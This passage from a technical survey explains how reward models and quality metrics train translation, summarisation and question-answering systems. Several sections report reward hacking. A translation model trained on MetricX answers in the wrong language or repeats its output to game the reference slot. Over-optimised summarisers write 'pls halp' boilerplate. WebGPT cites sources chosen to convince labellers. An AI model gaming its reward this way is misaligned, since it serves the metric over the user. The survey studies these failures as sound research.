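To keep the reward models from memorising the small set of 800 translations, the team also trained them on 90,000 translations of other texts, which a program scored against references. About 80% of the training batches came from this extra data. The main results include no run on the extra data alone, so they don't show how much of the 1.1-point gain came from the students.

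Ratings did better than comparisons in this study, whereas comparisons did better for the simulated robots of Christiano and colleagues. Differences between the experiments probably explain this. In the robot experiment, the alternative to comparisons was each clip's exact total reward, which varied widely in scale. Five-point human ratings avoid this problem, particularly after normalisation. The translation comparisons also contained less information than the ratings. The 800 translations yielded 800 ratings but only 400 pairs, and preferring one translation to another doesn't show whether both are excellent or both are useless.

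Another likely reason is that each comparison was between two translations of the same sentence, so the scores of different sentences had no common scale. Training needed a common scale because its baseline was the average reward across sentences. Comparisons of robot clips largely avoid this problem. This explanation is an inference from how the experiments worked. Kreutzer and colleagues themselves point to the small amount of data, ambiguous pairs and the lack of a way to normalise comparisons.

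Ratings still beat comparisons, by 28.2 to 27.8, when a program supplied both kinds of judgment, so inconsistent labellers are not the main explanation for the difference. Keeping only the eight most consistent raters made the reward model slightly more accurate but left the final BLEU score at 28.1. A difference of 0.3 points between the two forms of feedback in one small study is not enough to recommend ratings for every translation project. It does show that comparisons are not always better when labels are few and each labeller judges enough outputs for normalisation to work.

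### Corrections and error markings

*Correct Me If You Can* (Kreutzer, Berger and Riezler, 2020) tested two forms of feedback that, unlike a rating, show which words are wrong. Ten students, most of them training as translators or interpreters, reviewed German machine translations of English TED talks. They corrected some sentences and only marked the wrong words in others.

Correcting a sentence took about five times as long as marking its errors. The researchers trained the system on corrections as if they were reference translations. For markings, they gave each unmarked word a weight of 0.5 and each marked word a weight of −0.5, so that the system learned to make unmarked words more likely and marked words less likely.

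| Training data, about 1,000 sentences except where noted | BLEU |
|---|---|
| None | 23.9 |
| Corrections | 24.6 |
| One fifth of the corrections, similar effort to all the markings | 24.1 |
| Markings | 24.6 |
| Random markings | 24.1 |
| One score per sentence, computed from the corrections | 24.6 |
| One score per sentence, computed from the markings | 24.5 |

Markings were therefore the better use of people's time. Random markings gave a gain of 0.2 points, which again shows the effect of exposure to in-domain text, but here the human feedback clearly added to that gain. The location of the errors added very little, however, as reducing the markings to a single score per sentence lowered the result by only 0.1 points.

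Marking and correcting had different weaknesses. The students agreed much less about which words to mark than about which to correct, with an alpha of 0.20 against 0.54. Marking also cannot show that a word is missing or that the word order is wrong. When correcting, the students left only 0.3% of sentences untouched, compared with 26% when marking, so they must have changed many translations that were already acceptable. They also missed errors that read smoothly. For example, the system had turned "cadnano", the name of a software program, into "Caboano", and the corrected version kept the mistake.

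Three bilingual raters then compared the new translations with the original system's. Where the translations differed, they preferred the system trained on markings in 43% of cases and the original in 36%. For the system trained on corrections, the figures were 49% and 35%. Both kinds of feedback produced a modest improvement, and corrections may have had an advantage that the BLEU scores did not show. Although correcting took more work, 60% of the students said they preferred it.

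### Professional annotations as a source of rewards

Translation companies have since combined error marking with a reward model on a much larger scale. They use a scheme called Multidimensional Quality Metrics (MQM), in which professional translators highlight each error and assign it a category and a severity. A minor error generally adds 1 to the score and a major one adds 5, so a passage with one major and two minor errors scores 7, and one with no errors scores 0.

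Annual translation competitions have published MQM annotations since 2020, and researchers use them to train quality metrics. *MetricX-25 and GemSpanEval* (Juraska, Domhan and colleagues, 2025) describes one family of these metrics, Google's MetricX. MetricX is a language model with an output layer that returns one number. Its training starts with ratings between 0 and 100, mostly by non-experts, and continues with a mixture of those ratings and MQM scores. Some training examples have no reference translation, so MetricX can also score a translation using only the source text. It can therefore provide a reward for translations of any text in the source language, without anyone having to translate the text first.

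MetricX is therefore a reward model trained on ratings, except that professionals gave the most important ratings years earlier, to the output of other systems. This feedback is easy to reuse but has gaps. The MQM data that Juraska's team used covers only seven language pairs. It also contains few of the worst kinds of translation, so the team added artificial examples that leave out or add content, lack punctuation or are unrelated to the source. Even then, on test data from 2024, the version of MetricX-25 that needs no reference ranked pairs of translations the same way people did in only 55% of cases for English to German and 69% for English to Spanish, with ties counted.

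### TranslateGemma, reward by reward

The Google Translate Research Team (2026), in *TranslateGemma Technical Report*, used such metrics to turn Gemma 3, a general-purpose language model, into a translation system with downloadable weights. The model first learned to imitate translations, some written by people and the rest generated by Gemini, a larger model. The team chose the Gemini translations by best-of-n, generating 128 translations of each text and using MetricX to select the best. They then trained the model by reinforcement learning with five rewards.

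1. MetricX-24 scored the whole translation without a reference. The team reversed its scale so that a higher number meant a better translation.
2. AutoMQM, a version of Gemma 3 trained on MQM annotations, marked individual errors in the way a professional would. Each error lowered the reward of the words in it according to its severity.
3. ChrF counted the short sequences of letters that the translation shared with the one from Gemini. This was the only reward to use references.
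4. A naturalness rater penalised phrases that a native speaker would not use, unless the source was just as odd. It was the model being trained, with instructions to act as a judge.
5. A general reward model from the original training of Gemma 3 scored abilities such as reasoning and following instructions.

The algorithm adds the word-level rewards to the overall rewards, which apply equally to every word. Suppose each word in a good translation gets an overall reward of 0.5, but AutoMQM penalises one mistranslated word by 1. That word's total is −0.5, so it becomes less likely, while the other words become more likely. The team expects this to make training more efficient, but did not report how the system performs without word-level rewards.

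ChrF can also be enough on its own if good references exist. *The Price of Reasoning* (Jungo and An, 2026) used it as the only measure of translation quality when training models on Swiss legal texts.

The largest TranslateGemma model, with 27 billion parameters, improved the average MetricX score over 55 language pairs from 4.04 to 3.09, where lower is better. This is weak evidence of better translation, because MetricX was also used to select training data and as a reward. The score on COMET22, a learned metric not used as a reward, rose from 83.1 to 84.4.

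Professional translators also annotated translations in ten language pairs. By their MQM scores, the 27-billion-parameter model was better than Gemma 3 of the same size in seven pairs and about level in the two into German. The gains were largest for Serbian and Marathi, where the error score fell by 1.7 and 1.6 points. The model was worse from Japanese to English, scoring 13.4 against 11.6, because it mistranslated more names, although it made fewer errors of other kinds.

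Metric scores and human ratings can differ widely, as they did for the smaller TranslateGemma. The 12-billion-parameter model was better than the 27-billion-parameter Gemma 3 on both MetricX and COMET22, so a team relying on these metrics would have chosen it. But professional annotators rated it worse in seven of the ten language pairs, sometimes by a wide margin (15.8 against 10.4 for Serbian). The metric scores and human ratings did not cover the same texts or the same set of languages, which may account for part of the difference.

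The report compares the finished system only with the original Gemma 3, so the published results do not separate the effects of the two stages. As in the eBay study, imitation alone may have produced much of the improvement.

### How systems exploit a quality metric

A policy trained against a metric will learn to produce bad translations that the metric scores highly. For example, Liu, Ouyang and colleagues (2026), in *Mending the Holes*, trained LLaMAX, a multilingual language model, with MetricX-24 as the only reward and no references. Afterwards, 92% of its translations were in the wrong language. MetricX-24 could not reliably detect which language the user had asked for. When the task was to translate an English sentence into Chinese, it gave a Korean translation a score of −2.36, on a scale from −25 (worst) to 0 (best).

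The team saw several other exploits. Some outputs paraphrased the English source in English. Others left out part of the source or added sentences that were not in it, even though MetricX's training data included artificial examples of both faults. One very small model learned to write every translation twice. MetricX accepts an optional reference after the translation, so it treated the second copy as a reference that matched the first perfectly. The larger models never repeated their translations.

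The team's fix, WALAR, adds two checks to the reward. A language identifier gives any output in the wrong language the minimum score of −25. Because some outputs mix languages, a second program first masks the foreign passages. The other check matches words in the source with words of similar meaning in the translation. If the source has 10 words, the translation has 12 and the program finds 9 matches, then 90% of the source words and 75% of the translation's words have a match. Omissions lower the first percentage and additions lower the second. The team multiplies the harmonic mean of the two, 0.82 in this example, by 20 and adds it to the MetricX score.

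| Reward | Outputs in the wrong language | Average length in tokens | BLEU | xCOMET |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (original LLaMAX) | 7.7% | 83 | 15.7 | 65.7 |
| MetricX | 92.4% | 40 | 1.5 | 0.0 |
| MetricX and language check | 4.0% | 79 | 12.4 | 70.8 |
| MetricX, language check and word matching | 4.4% | 65 | 18.1 | 70.3 |

The human reference translations averaged 62 tokens. The last two columns cover translations from seven languages into many others. The BLEU version used here suits many languages. xCOMET is a learned metric, and outputs in the wrong language get its minimum score.

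In the third row, with only the language check in place, xCOMET rose by five points, but BLEU was lower than before any training and the translations were much too long. xCOMET and MetricX are similar enough to miss the same faults, while BLEU avoids this weakness because it compares words with a reference. Word matching brought the length close to that of the references. It also needs a suitable weight, as raising the multiplier from 20 to 25 made the results worse on every metric.

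Evaluators preferred the repaired model to the original in 42% of comparisons for Azerbaijani to Portuguese and 51% for English to Kannada. They preferred the original in about 24% and 10%, respectively, and called the rest ties. The same method improved the 4-billion-parameter TranslateGemma, especially for Swahili, so training it with five rewards had left room for further gains from such training.

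Reward hacking is harder to spot when the damage is small. In *Reference-Free Reinforcement Learning Fine-Tuning for MT*, Garcia-Estrada, Escolano and Fonallosa (2026) trained two sizes of a translation model on 13 languages. The reward averaged a learned quality metric and a measure of how close the translation's meaning is to the source. Overlap with reference translations improved for all 13 languages, by up to 5 points for Traditional Chinese. For Yoruba, however, the larger model gained only 0.1 points, and its COMET22 score fell slightly. The researchers suspect reward hacking. The quality metric was also worse at ranking Yoruba translations before training began, which suggests testing the metric on each language before training. In a small study on four languages, people noticed the large gains but not the small ones.

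### Quality metrics and reward models

Gehrmann (2025), in *Reward Models Are Metrics in a Trench Coat*, argues that quality metrics and reward models are one subject that researchers have studied under two names. Both take a piece of generated text and return a score meant to match human judgment, but researchers use metrics to evaluate systems and reward models to train them. In a sample of papers from 2021 to 2025, fewer than 10% of citations crossed from one field to the other. According to Gehrmann, the 2022 paper by Ouyang and colleagues on following instructions cites none of the earlier work on reinforcement learning for text generation.

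To show the downside of this, Gehrmann ran CometKiwi, a 2022 translation metric with 550 million parameters, on the difficult part of a benchmark for reward models. The task is to pick the translation that people rated higher.

| Judge | German to English | English to German | Chinese to English | English to Chinese |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 71% | 61% | 77% | 80% |
| Aya Expanse, 32 billion parameters | 62% | 69% | 76% | 79% |
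| CometKiwi | 59% | 68% | 59% | 86% |

The benchmark's creators had concluded that difficult translations needed more sophisticated reward models, but they hadn't tested any translation metrics. A small, three-year-old metric did better than both large models on translations into Chinese and nearly matched the best for German, but it was clearly worse on translations into English. These results support testing metrics and reward models on the same benchmarks, but they don't show that specialised metrics are better in general.

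Gehrmann does not want the two fields to merge completely. Once a system has trained on a score, that score is a less reliable measure of its quality, so developers need other measures not used in training. These should also differ in kind from the reward. In the LLaMAX experiments, BLEU and a simple token count exposed the overlong translations, while xCOMET did not, even though it was not part of the reward.

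## Training a summariser

Summarisation researchers, like translation researchers, first trained their systems to score well on a quality metric. They turned to human judgments after seeing what kind of text scored well.

### ROUGE as a reward

ROUGE-1 counts the words that a summary shares with a reference summary, ROUGE-2 counts shared pairs of neighbouring words, and ROUGE-L finds the longest series of words that both texts contain in the same order. If the reference is "The council has not approved the new bridge" and a system writes "The council has approved the new bridge", all seven words of the system's summary are in the reference, so its precision is 100%. It contains seven of the reference's eight words, so its recall is 87.5%. Researchers usually report the harmonic mean of the two, which here gives a ROUGE-1 score of 93 out of 100, even though the summary is false. A true summary,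 "Councillors have yet to permit another river crossing", scores zero because it shares no words with the reference.

In *A Deep Reinforced Model for Abstractive Summarization* (2017), Paulus, Xiong and Socher used ROUGE-L as the reward for a system that summarised CNN and Daily Mail articles. For 100 articles, five crowd workers then rated each summary from 1 to 10.

| Training | ROUGE-1 | ROUGE-L | Readability | Relevance |
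|---|---|---|---|---|
| Imitating reference summaries | 38.3 | 35.5 | 6.76 | 7.14 |
| ROUGE-L as the reward | 41.2 | 39.1 | 4.18 | 6.32 |
| Both combined | 39.9 | 36.9 | 7.04 | 7.45 |

Training on ROUGE alone gave the highest scores and by far the least readable text. One summary of a Formula 1 report ended in fragments such as "Lewis Hamilton has." and stray full stops. It still scored 50 on ROUGE-1, while the imitation system's summary of the same article scored 42. A fragment barely lowers the score if its words also occur in the reference. Adding imitation to the objective solved the problem because it favours word sequences that people write. The KL penalty has a similar effect in later projects.

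### A reward learned from existing ratings

ROUGE ranks summarisation systems in roughly the order that people do. Such rankings average over many articles, so errors on individual summaries cancel out, but reinforcement learning depends on the score of each summary. Böhm and colleagues checked those scores against crowd workers' ratings of 2,500 summaries, five for each of 500 news articles. The correlation was between 0.26 and 0.29, depending on the version of ROUGE. They counted a summary as good if its average rating was high and among the best two for its article. Only about 40% of the summaries that ROUGE picked out as good met this standard.

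They then fitted reward models to the ratings. These models read the article and the summary but need no reference summary. The best one learned from pairs of summaries, using the ratings only to decide which of the two was better. On summaries held back from training, its scores had a correlation of 0.51 with the ratings, and 56% of the summaries it picked out were good. A version that predicted the ratings directly had a correlation of 0.49.

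The cleanest test of the new reward used the same summariser and changed only the reward. Three people rated the summaries of 20 articles on a three-point scale. The average rating was 2.20 with the learned reward and 1.75 with ROUGE as the reward, a statistically significant difference despite the small sample. The summariser trained with the learned reward had lower ROUGE scores, so judging by ROUGE alone would have favoured the worse system.

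This summariser first selects sentences from the article, and a separate component then rewrites them. The reward trained only the selection, so it could not correct errors made in rewriting. In one article, the boxer Pacquiao promised to be on time after his opponent Mayweather had turned up late, but the summary attributed the promise to Mayweather.

### Labellers who rewarded copying

Ziegler and colleagues collected new judgments instead of reusing old ones. They trained GPT-2, a language model with 774 million parameters, on four tasks: continuing fiction cheerfully, continuing it with vivid description, summarising Reddit posts and summarising news articles. Labellers chose the best of four outputs, so they could compare four options after reading each prompt once. The reward model used the Bradley-Terry formula with four terms in the denominator instead of two.

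On the style tasks, after training on 5,000 choices, the policy wrote continuations that people preferred to the original model's 88% of the time for cheerfulness and 86% for description. Collecting 20,000 choices brought no further improvement.

The policy trained on 60,000 human choices mostly learned to copy. It reproduced whole sentences from the source 71% of the time for Reddit posts and 98% of the time for news articles. Labellers preferred its summaries to human-written ones for 96% of Reddit posts and 84% of news articles. They slightly preferred the source's first three sentences to the policy's summary, choosing them in 55% of comparisons on Reddit and 60% on news.

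The researchers instructed labellers to penalise inaccurate statements but gave no instructions about copying. The original model sometimes copied sentences, and these were accurate, so training reinforced copying. When the researchers checked 30 summaries from each dataset themselves, the copying policy was accurate in 26 for Reddit and 29 for news. A model that imitated the reference summaries was accurate in only 8 and 19. A policy trained by imitation and then human feedback copied much less, but was accurate in only 11 and 20.

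Accuracy only partly explains why labellers preferred copied sentences to summaries written by people. Ziegler and colleagues suspect that some labellers mainly checked for copying because it is a quick way to confirm accuracy. Two researchers choosing among the same four Reddit summaries agreed about 60% of the time, compared with 25% by chance. A researcher and a hired labeller agreed much less often (the paper gives both 38% and 46%). The labels also went into training almost immediately, so by the time the labelling company identified a careless worker, the reward model might already have been trained on their answers.

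A programming error caused a different failure in the cheerfulness task. It reversed the sign of the reward, so training favoured the text that labellers would rate worst. This would usually produce gibberish, but the error also reversed the sign of the KL penalty, and the model kept writing natural sentences. Because labellers had instructions to reject sexually explicit text, however cheerful, the model soon wrote only explicit text, even when the prompt was innocent.

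The researchers were asleep and found the problem only after the run had finished. They suggest letting any labeller stop a training run, just as Toyota's factory workers can pull a cord to halt production. Reading a few samples every hour would also have exposed the fault. A chart of the reward probably wouldn't have shown it, because the reversed reward would have risen as usual.

### Training the labellers first

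Stiennon and colleagues, a team with several of the same members, wanted to close this gap between what labellers rewarded and what the researchers meant by quality. They collected judgments in large batches instead of continuously, and stayed in close contact with their labellers. Their data came from about three million Reddit posts whose writers had added a short summary. Filtering left 123,169 posts with summaries of 24 to 48 tokens, a narrow range meant to limit the influence of length on people's judgments. About two thirds of the posts are about relationships. The team did not train on news articles because their first three sentences already summarise them well, unlike those of Reddit posts.

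They trained and supervised labellers as follows.

1. The researchers compared many summaries themselves, discussed their disagreements with a few labellers and then wrote the instructions.
2. New labellers did paid practice comparisons. For some of these, they immediately learned which summary the researchers preferred and why. The team kept people who were fast enough and agreed with the researchers often enough.
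3. Before seeing a post, labellers read the summaries alone and wrote down what they took them to mean. This revealed ambiguities that are easy to overlook once one knows the story.
4. They then read the post and marked on a nine-point scale which summary was better and how sure they were.
5. Between 10% and 20% of each person's comparisons came from a shared set. The team used these to measure agreement, discuss difficult cases and dismiss the least reliable labellers.

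On one set of comparisons, labellers agreed with researchers 77% of the time, about as often as researchers agreed with each other (73%). With two options, chance agreement is 50%. Across the training data, two labellers agreed 72% of the time. Taking the majority vote of three labellers raised agreement with the researchers from 72% to 77%, but the team usually preferred to use the extra labels for new comparisons.

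The final dataset had 64,832 comparisons. The larger of the two main reward models, with 6.7 billion parameters, predicted a labeller's choice about as well as another labeller's choice would. Doubling the number of comparisons improved accuracy by about 1.1 percentage points, and doubling the size of the model by about 1.8. The model was also sensitive to small but important changes. When the researchers swapped the roles of the people in a summary, it scored the original higher 97% of the time.

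The reward model also had weaknesses, including a bias towards longer summaries. When a labeller had improved a summary by shortening it, the reward model scored the new version higher less than two thirds of the time, while other people preferred it in about 76% of cases. For posts from a forum where users tell embarrassing stories, the smaller reward model, with 1.3 billion parameters, usually scored a summary higher when "What should I do?" was added at the end, although the writers were not asking for advice.

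The policy started as a model that imitated the Reddit users' summaries, and PPO then trained it on a million of its own summaries. The KL penalty had a β of 0.05. By the end, the larger policy's KL divergence from its starting point was 14, so the penalty reduced its reward by 0.7 points. A gap of 0.7 corresponds to a 67% preference under the Bradley-Terry formula. This training run took about 320 days of GPU time, spread over many processors.

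### Results on Reddit posts and news

Labellers preferred the larger policy's summaries to the Reddit users' about 70% of the time. They preferred the smaller policy's summaries 61% of the time, but preferred those of a model ten times its size, trained only by imitation, 43% of the time.

Some of this advantage came from length, since the policies had learned to write longer summaries within the limit. After estimating how much length affected preferences, the researchers calculated that the larger policy's win rate would drop by about 5 points, to 65%, if both summaries were equally long. Length therefore explained about a third of its lead over imitation. The rest came mainly from covering more of the important information in the post. The larger policy also copied slightly less from the source than the imitation model did, so the earlier failure did not recur.

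The team then tested the Reddit policies on news articles without further training. Labellers rated the summaries from 1 to 7.

| Summary | Average length in characters | Overall quality |
|---|---|---|
| Model imitating Reddit summaries | 127 | 4.41 |
| Policy trained on feedback about Reddit summaries | 175 | 5.25 |
| Model imitating news summaries | 300 | 5.40 |
| Reference summary from the news site | 314 | 5.54 |
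| T5, a larger model imitating news summaries | 316 | 5.92 |
| First three sentences of the article | 475 | 6.23 |

The three models other than T5 have 6.7 billion parameters each. Human feedback on Reddit summaries almost made up for the policy's lack of training on news, even though its summaries were little more than half as long as the news model's. Much of what the labellers had taught the policy therefore applied to summaries in general.

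The bottom row gives a reason to be cautious about reference summaries. The researchers examined 20 cases where labellers had strongly preferred the article's first three sentences to the reference. In 13 of them, the reference left out a key point, often because the news site had written its highlights for readers who had already seen the headline. In 10, the reference contained information not in the article. Beating a dataset's reference summaries is weak evidence of quality until someone has read a sample of those references.

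### Optimising ever harder

Stiennon and colleagues also tested how far they could optimise a policy against a reward model before the reward model stopped being a useful guide. They trained a series of policies against an earlier reward model, lowering the KL penalty each time, and labellers compared the results with the reference summaries. The policies improved at first, but as the penalty weakened, labellers' actual preference for the summaries fell further below what the reward model predicted. Eventually, the summaries got worse as their predicted scores rose.

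The last policy in the series, with a KL divergence of 250, produced much the same summary for every post. For a tenant whose fridge had been broken for a month, the summary began "landlord stubbornly postponees gettin fridge repair despite tried reasonable compromise offer???" It then mentioned financial and personal harm, included swearing, and ended with "pls halp". Summaries of other posts also contained a stubborn opponent, a rejected compromise and the same plea. These elements are common in posts asking for advice, and the plea is consistent with the smaller reward model's tendency to favour requests for help. The summaries still reflected the gist of each post, which may be why the reward model kept scoring them highly.

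Best-of-n can't drift this far in practice. Even picking the best of 2,048 summaries gives a KL divergence of at most 6.6, by the formula given earlier. Labellers found summaries from best-of-n and PPO about equally good at the same average reward, although PPO had moved further from the starting model.

The team also used best-of-n to compare the learned reward with ROUGE. Quality peaked sooner and at a much lower level when summaries were selected by ROUGE, and then declined. ROUGE also became less informative as the summaries improved. It matched labellers' preferences on about 57% of pairs from the imitation models but about 50%, or chance level, on pairs from the larger human-feedback policy. The learned reward matched their preferences on 62% of the pairs from that policy.

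### Disagreement and factual accuracy

Even trained labellers often disagree about summaries. In *The Impact of Preference Agreement in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Gooding and Mansoor (2023) studied comparisons from the Reddit dataset that several people had labelled. In one, 22 people split evenly between two similar summaries of a post about planning a road trip. In another, all 22 chose the summary that explained that the married man the post's writer was dating had separated from his wife.

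They trained four reward models on 2,000 comparisons each, chosen for high agreement, for low agreement, for a mixture of levels, or at random. The mixture gave the most accurate predictions of labellers' choices on new pairs, and the low-agreement set gave by far the least accurate. Stiennon and colleagues similarly found that leaving out uncertain labels, or labellers with poor agreement, did not improve their reward model. Reward models seem to learn distinctions from close comparisons that they don't learn from obvious ones, provided the training data includes both.

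Gooding and Mansoor compared the reward models' scores with experts' ratings of news summaries and found that the model that best predicted preferences was not the best at assessing factual accuracy. In the table, 1 means that the two rankings are identical and 0 means that they are unrelated.

| Score | Factual consistency with the article | Relevance | Coherence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reward model, high agreement | 0.75 | 0.51 | 0.35 |
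| Reward model, mixed agreement | 0.35 | 0.74 | 0.54 |
| Reward model, random selection | 0.69 | 0.60 | 0.47 |
| Reward model, low agreement | 0.29 | 0.09 | −0.13 |
| ROUGE-2 | 0.59 | 0.29 | 0.16 |

The mixed set produced a reward model that was good at recognising relevant and coherent summaries but worse than ROUGE-2 at recognising accurate ones, possibly because people tend to agree when there is a clear factual error but decide closer cases on other grounds. The training sets were small and the models had learned from Reddit posts, so the exact figures may not hold for other projects. The results are still a good reason to test how well a reward model recognises factual accuracy, separately from its overall accuracy.

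Labellers can also knowingly accept an error. Stiennon and colleagues describe a post by a bride who fears that shopping for a dress will make her cry about her absent mother. One summary claimed that she had doubts about trying on dresses, which she never wrote. Four of seven labellers preferred it to an accurate summary that left out most of the story. The researchers chose this case to illustrate a hard choice, so it doesn't show how common the problem is. But their instructions gave accuracy less weight than capturing the essence of the post and writing clearly. A policy trained on such choices can gain reward by covering more, even if some of what it adds is slightly wrong. Where a false statement is worse than a missing one, as in a medical summary, labellers should judge accuracy separately.

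### Summarising whole books

To compare two summaries of a novel properly, labellers have to read the novel, which took them more than 12 hours on average. In *Recursively Summarizing Books with Human Feedback*, Wu, Ouyang and colleagues (2021) avoided this by dividing the task into small pieces that people could judge in minutes.

A program cuts the book into passages of about 600 tokens, roughly 200 passages for a typical book. The model summarises each passage, with its summaries of earlier passages as context. The program then joins these summaries, 10 to 13 at a time, and the model summarises the result. This repeats until one summary covers the book, usually after three rounds of summarising summaries. The same model, a version of GPT-3 with 175 billion parameters, writes the summaries at every level.

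At every level, labellers read the text the model had been given and compared summaries of it for coverage, accuracy and coherence. At higher levels, they also considered whether a summary described larger themes instead of listing events. To avoid rewarding length, they judged how well each summary used its space. At the lowest level, they compared summaries of a passage from the book. Above that, they compared summaries of summaries and did not check them against the book.

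This saved a great deal of time but hid some errors. In one scene of *Pride and Prejudice*, a man asks for a character's hand for a dance, but the model's summary had him asking for her hand in marriage. A labeller at the next level would be unable to tell that a summary repeating the proposal was wrong. Wu and colleagues considered letting labellers consult the original text, but this would have made the labellers' task harder, and the model could take in only 2,048 tokens at a time.

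The team tested finished summaries of the 40 most popular books of 2020, which the model could not have seen in training. Two labellers read each book, wrote their own summaries and rated the other summaries. Their judgments of the model's summaries agreed nearly 80% of the time. Just over 5% of the best model's summaries scored 6 out of 7 and more than 15% scored 5, ratings that some human-written summaries also received. On average, however, the model's summaries were much worse than people's. They also scored lower than its summaries at any single level, because errors accumulated from one level to the next.

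The most common complaint was that the model confused characters and attributed actions to the wrong person. It often missed the point of a story, and one summary of Barack Obama's memoir *A Promised Land* never mentioned his presidency. It also added information from outside the book. Its summary of a prequel to *The Hunger Games* included characters who appear only in the original trilogy. Novels were generally harder than non-fiction, and many summaries read like lists of events.

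More feedback at the higher levels did not help. A model trained only on the opening part of each book, up to the first summary of summaries, did about as well as one trained on all levels, and the last model trained on all levels was worse than the one before it. The researchers could not fully explain this. It was probably partly because labellers agreed less when the summaries they worked from were incoherent, so the feedback was poorest where errors had accumulated.

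The project also answered whether labellers' time would be better spent writing good summaries for the model to imitate, which the Reddit study had left open. On passages from the start of books, a smaller model trained on 10,000 demonstrations and 10,000 comparisons clearly beat one trained on 20,000 demonstrations. With half as much data, the two approaches were about equal. A demonstration took 6.5 minutes, including reading, and a comparison took 1.8 minutes when labellers compared three summaries of the same passage. At those rates, the second 10,000 demonstrations would take about 1,080 hours and the 10,000 comparisons only 300. Comparisons are a better use of labellers' time than demonstrations except at the very beginning, when the model's summaries are too poor to be worth comparing.

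Current language models can read an entire book at once, so they no longer need to work from summaries of summaries, but labellers still can't read a book in a few minutes. A team that has labellers judge summaries of long documents from extracts should also pay a few people to read some of the documents in full, because no one can spot errors like the marriage proposal from extracts alone.

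## Training a question answerer whose claims can be checked

A labeller can compare a summary with the original text, but has no such text when judging an answer to "Why do strawberries have their seeds on the outside?" Unless labellers already know the answer or look it up, they can judge only how convincing the response looks, and a policy trained on their judgments will learn to give convincing responses. Researchers have tried to solve this problem by giving labellers evidence they can use to check the response.

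### Right or wrong answers in a given text

Answers are easiest to check in extractive question answering, where the system gets a question and a passage that contains the answer, and marks the words that answer the question. A user who sees those words highlighted in the passage can give bandit feedback by saying whether the answer is right.

*Simulating Bandit Learning from User Feedback for Extractive Question Answering* (Gao, Choi and Artzi, 2022) used six existing datasets to simulate such users. A program gave a reward of 1 when the system marked exactly the words the dataset listed as the answer, and −0.1 otherwise. The researchers first trained the system on a few correct answers, since random guesses would nearly all be wrong. It then learned from right-or-wrong feedback alone, using a method similar to REINFORCE. The scores below measure how well the marked words overlap with the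 correct answer, from 0 to 100.

| Dataset | 64 correct answers | Same, after feedback | 1,024 correct answers | Same, after feedback | All correct answers, no feedback |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SQuAD | 18.0 | 81.6 | 78.0 | 85.2 | 92.3 |
| HotpotQA | 24.8 | 67.5 | 66.2 | 70.5 | 80.0 |
| Natural Questions | 21.8 | 61.8 | 61.8 | 67.9 | 81.2 |
| NewsQA | 20.6 | 1.1 | 55.1 | 56.3 | 71.0 |
| TriviaQA | 16.2 | 17.5 | 34.2 | 62.1 | 78.6 |
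| SearchQA | 34.4 | 3.1 | 65.0 | 70.3 | 83.8 |

Feedback turned a nearly useless system into a decent one on the first three datasets, but on NewsQA and SearchQA it undid what the system had learned from 64 examples. Gao and colleagues suspect that the datasets' annotations caused this. Questions in SearchQA and TriviaQA were matched to web texts automatically, so the simulated user probably rejected some good answers. When the system started from 1,024 examples instead, feedback raised its scores on all six datasets.

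Occasional mistakes by users matter less. Where learning had worked, reversing 8% of the feedback hardly changed the final score. But with 20% reversed and only 64 starting examples, learning could fail even on SQuAD. The researchers also moved a system trained on SearchQA to SQuAD, where feedback alone raised its score from 45 to 84. A team entering a new subject area may therefore be able to start with an existing system and let users correct it.

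*Continually Improving Extractive QA via Human Feedback* (Gao, Chen and colleagues, 2023) tested the idea with real users, who asked questions and marked each answer as correct, partly correct or wrong. The system also had to recognise questions that the text did not answer. In each of nine rounds, it collected 200 interactions and learned from them, and its answers improved over time. The total of 1,800 interactions is far smaller than the roughly 100,000 in the largest simulations, so even a modest product could collect enough real feedback to be useful.

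All of this assumes that the passage is correct and that somebody has already found it. For most questions people ask, the system has to find the evidence itself.

### Answers with sources from the web

WebGPT, the browsing system that Nakano and colleagues built on GPT-3, answers questions from a Reddit forum called Explain Like I'm Five. At each step, the model receives the question, the passages it has saved, its past actions and part of the current page. It replies with a command, such as searching, following a link, scrolling or saving a quotation. The browser saves a quotation only if the words appear on the page. When browsing ends, the model writes an answer from the question and the saved passages. The researchers blocked Reddit and Quora so the model could not copy people's answers.

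The researchers collected 6,209 demonstrations of people using the browser and 21,548 comparisons of answers. A demonstration took about 15 minutes and a comparison about 10, for a total of roughly 5,100 hours. Comparisons took this long because labellers rated how trustworthy each source was, marked how well the sources supported each claim, and then decided which answer was more useful overall. A claim counted as supported if a reliable source backed it or if it was common knowledge.

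Two labellers agreed 73% of the time, about as often as the labellers of Reddit summaries. Nakano and colleagues argue that sources help labellers agree, because it is easier to define when a passage supports a claim than to settle whether the claim is true.

The best system had 175 billion parameters and used a reward model to choose the best of 64 answers. People preferred its answers to those of the human demonstrators 56% of the time. One would not normally expect imitation alone to exceed 50%, so the comparisons probably contributed something that the demonstrations could not.

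Evaluators also preferred WebGPT's answers to the highest-voted Reddit answers 69% of the time. For this test, the researchers removed WebGPT's citations, hired new contractors and gave them only brief instructions. The researchers consider this result less meaningful than the 56%, because many questions on the forum get only a few careless answers and the two styles are easy to tell apart.

Reinforcement learning added little. People preferred best-of-64 to a single answer from the imitation model 68% of the time, while PPO training reached 58%. Combining the two was hardly better than best-of-n alone. Nakano and colleagues suggest several reasons:

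- With 64 attempts, the system can visit many more websites and judge afterwards which of them were useful.
- The reward model had learned mostly from answers by imitation and best-of-n policies, so PPO could more easily exploit its errors.
- PPO makes a policy's answers less varied, which leaves best-of-n less to choose from.

Much of the gap the researchers first saw between PPO and imitation also disappeared once they tuned the imitation model properly. Anyone who reports a gain from reinforcement learning should show that they tuned the baseline as carefully.

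WebGPT did less well on TruthfulQA, a set of questions that invite common misconceptions. Its answers were true 75% of the time, and both true and informative 54% of the time. When asked whether making a wish leads to success, it answered that thought can make wishes come true, and quoted an unreliable website. Nakano and colleagues warn that their procedure rewards a model for choosing sources that labellers will find convincing, even if those sources are a poor sample of the evidence. WebGPT also tended to accept the assumptions in a question.

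### Verbatim quotes and separate judgments

*Teaching language models to support answers with verified quotes* (Menick, Trebacz and colleagues, 2022) describes GopherCite, a DeepMind system with 280 billion parameters. GopherCite passes the user's question to Google instead of browsing, reads long extracts from the results and writes an answer followed by one quotation. While GopherCite writes the quotation, the software allows only words that continue an exact passage from the source, so GopherCite cannot invent a quotation.

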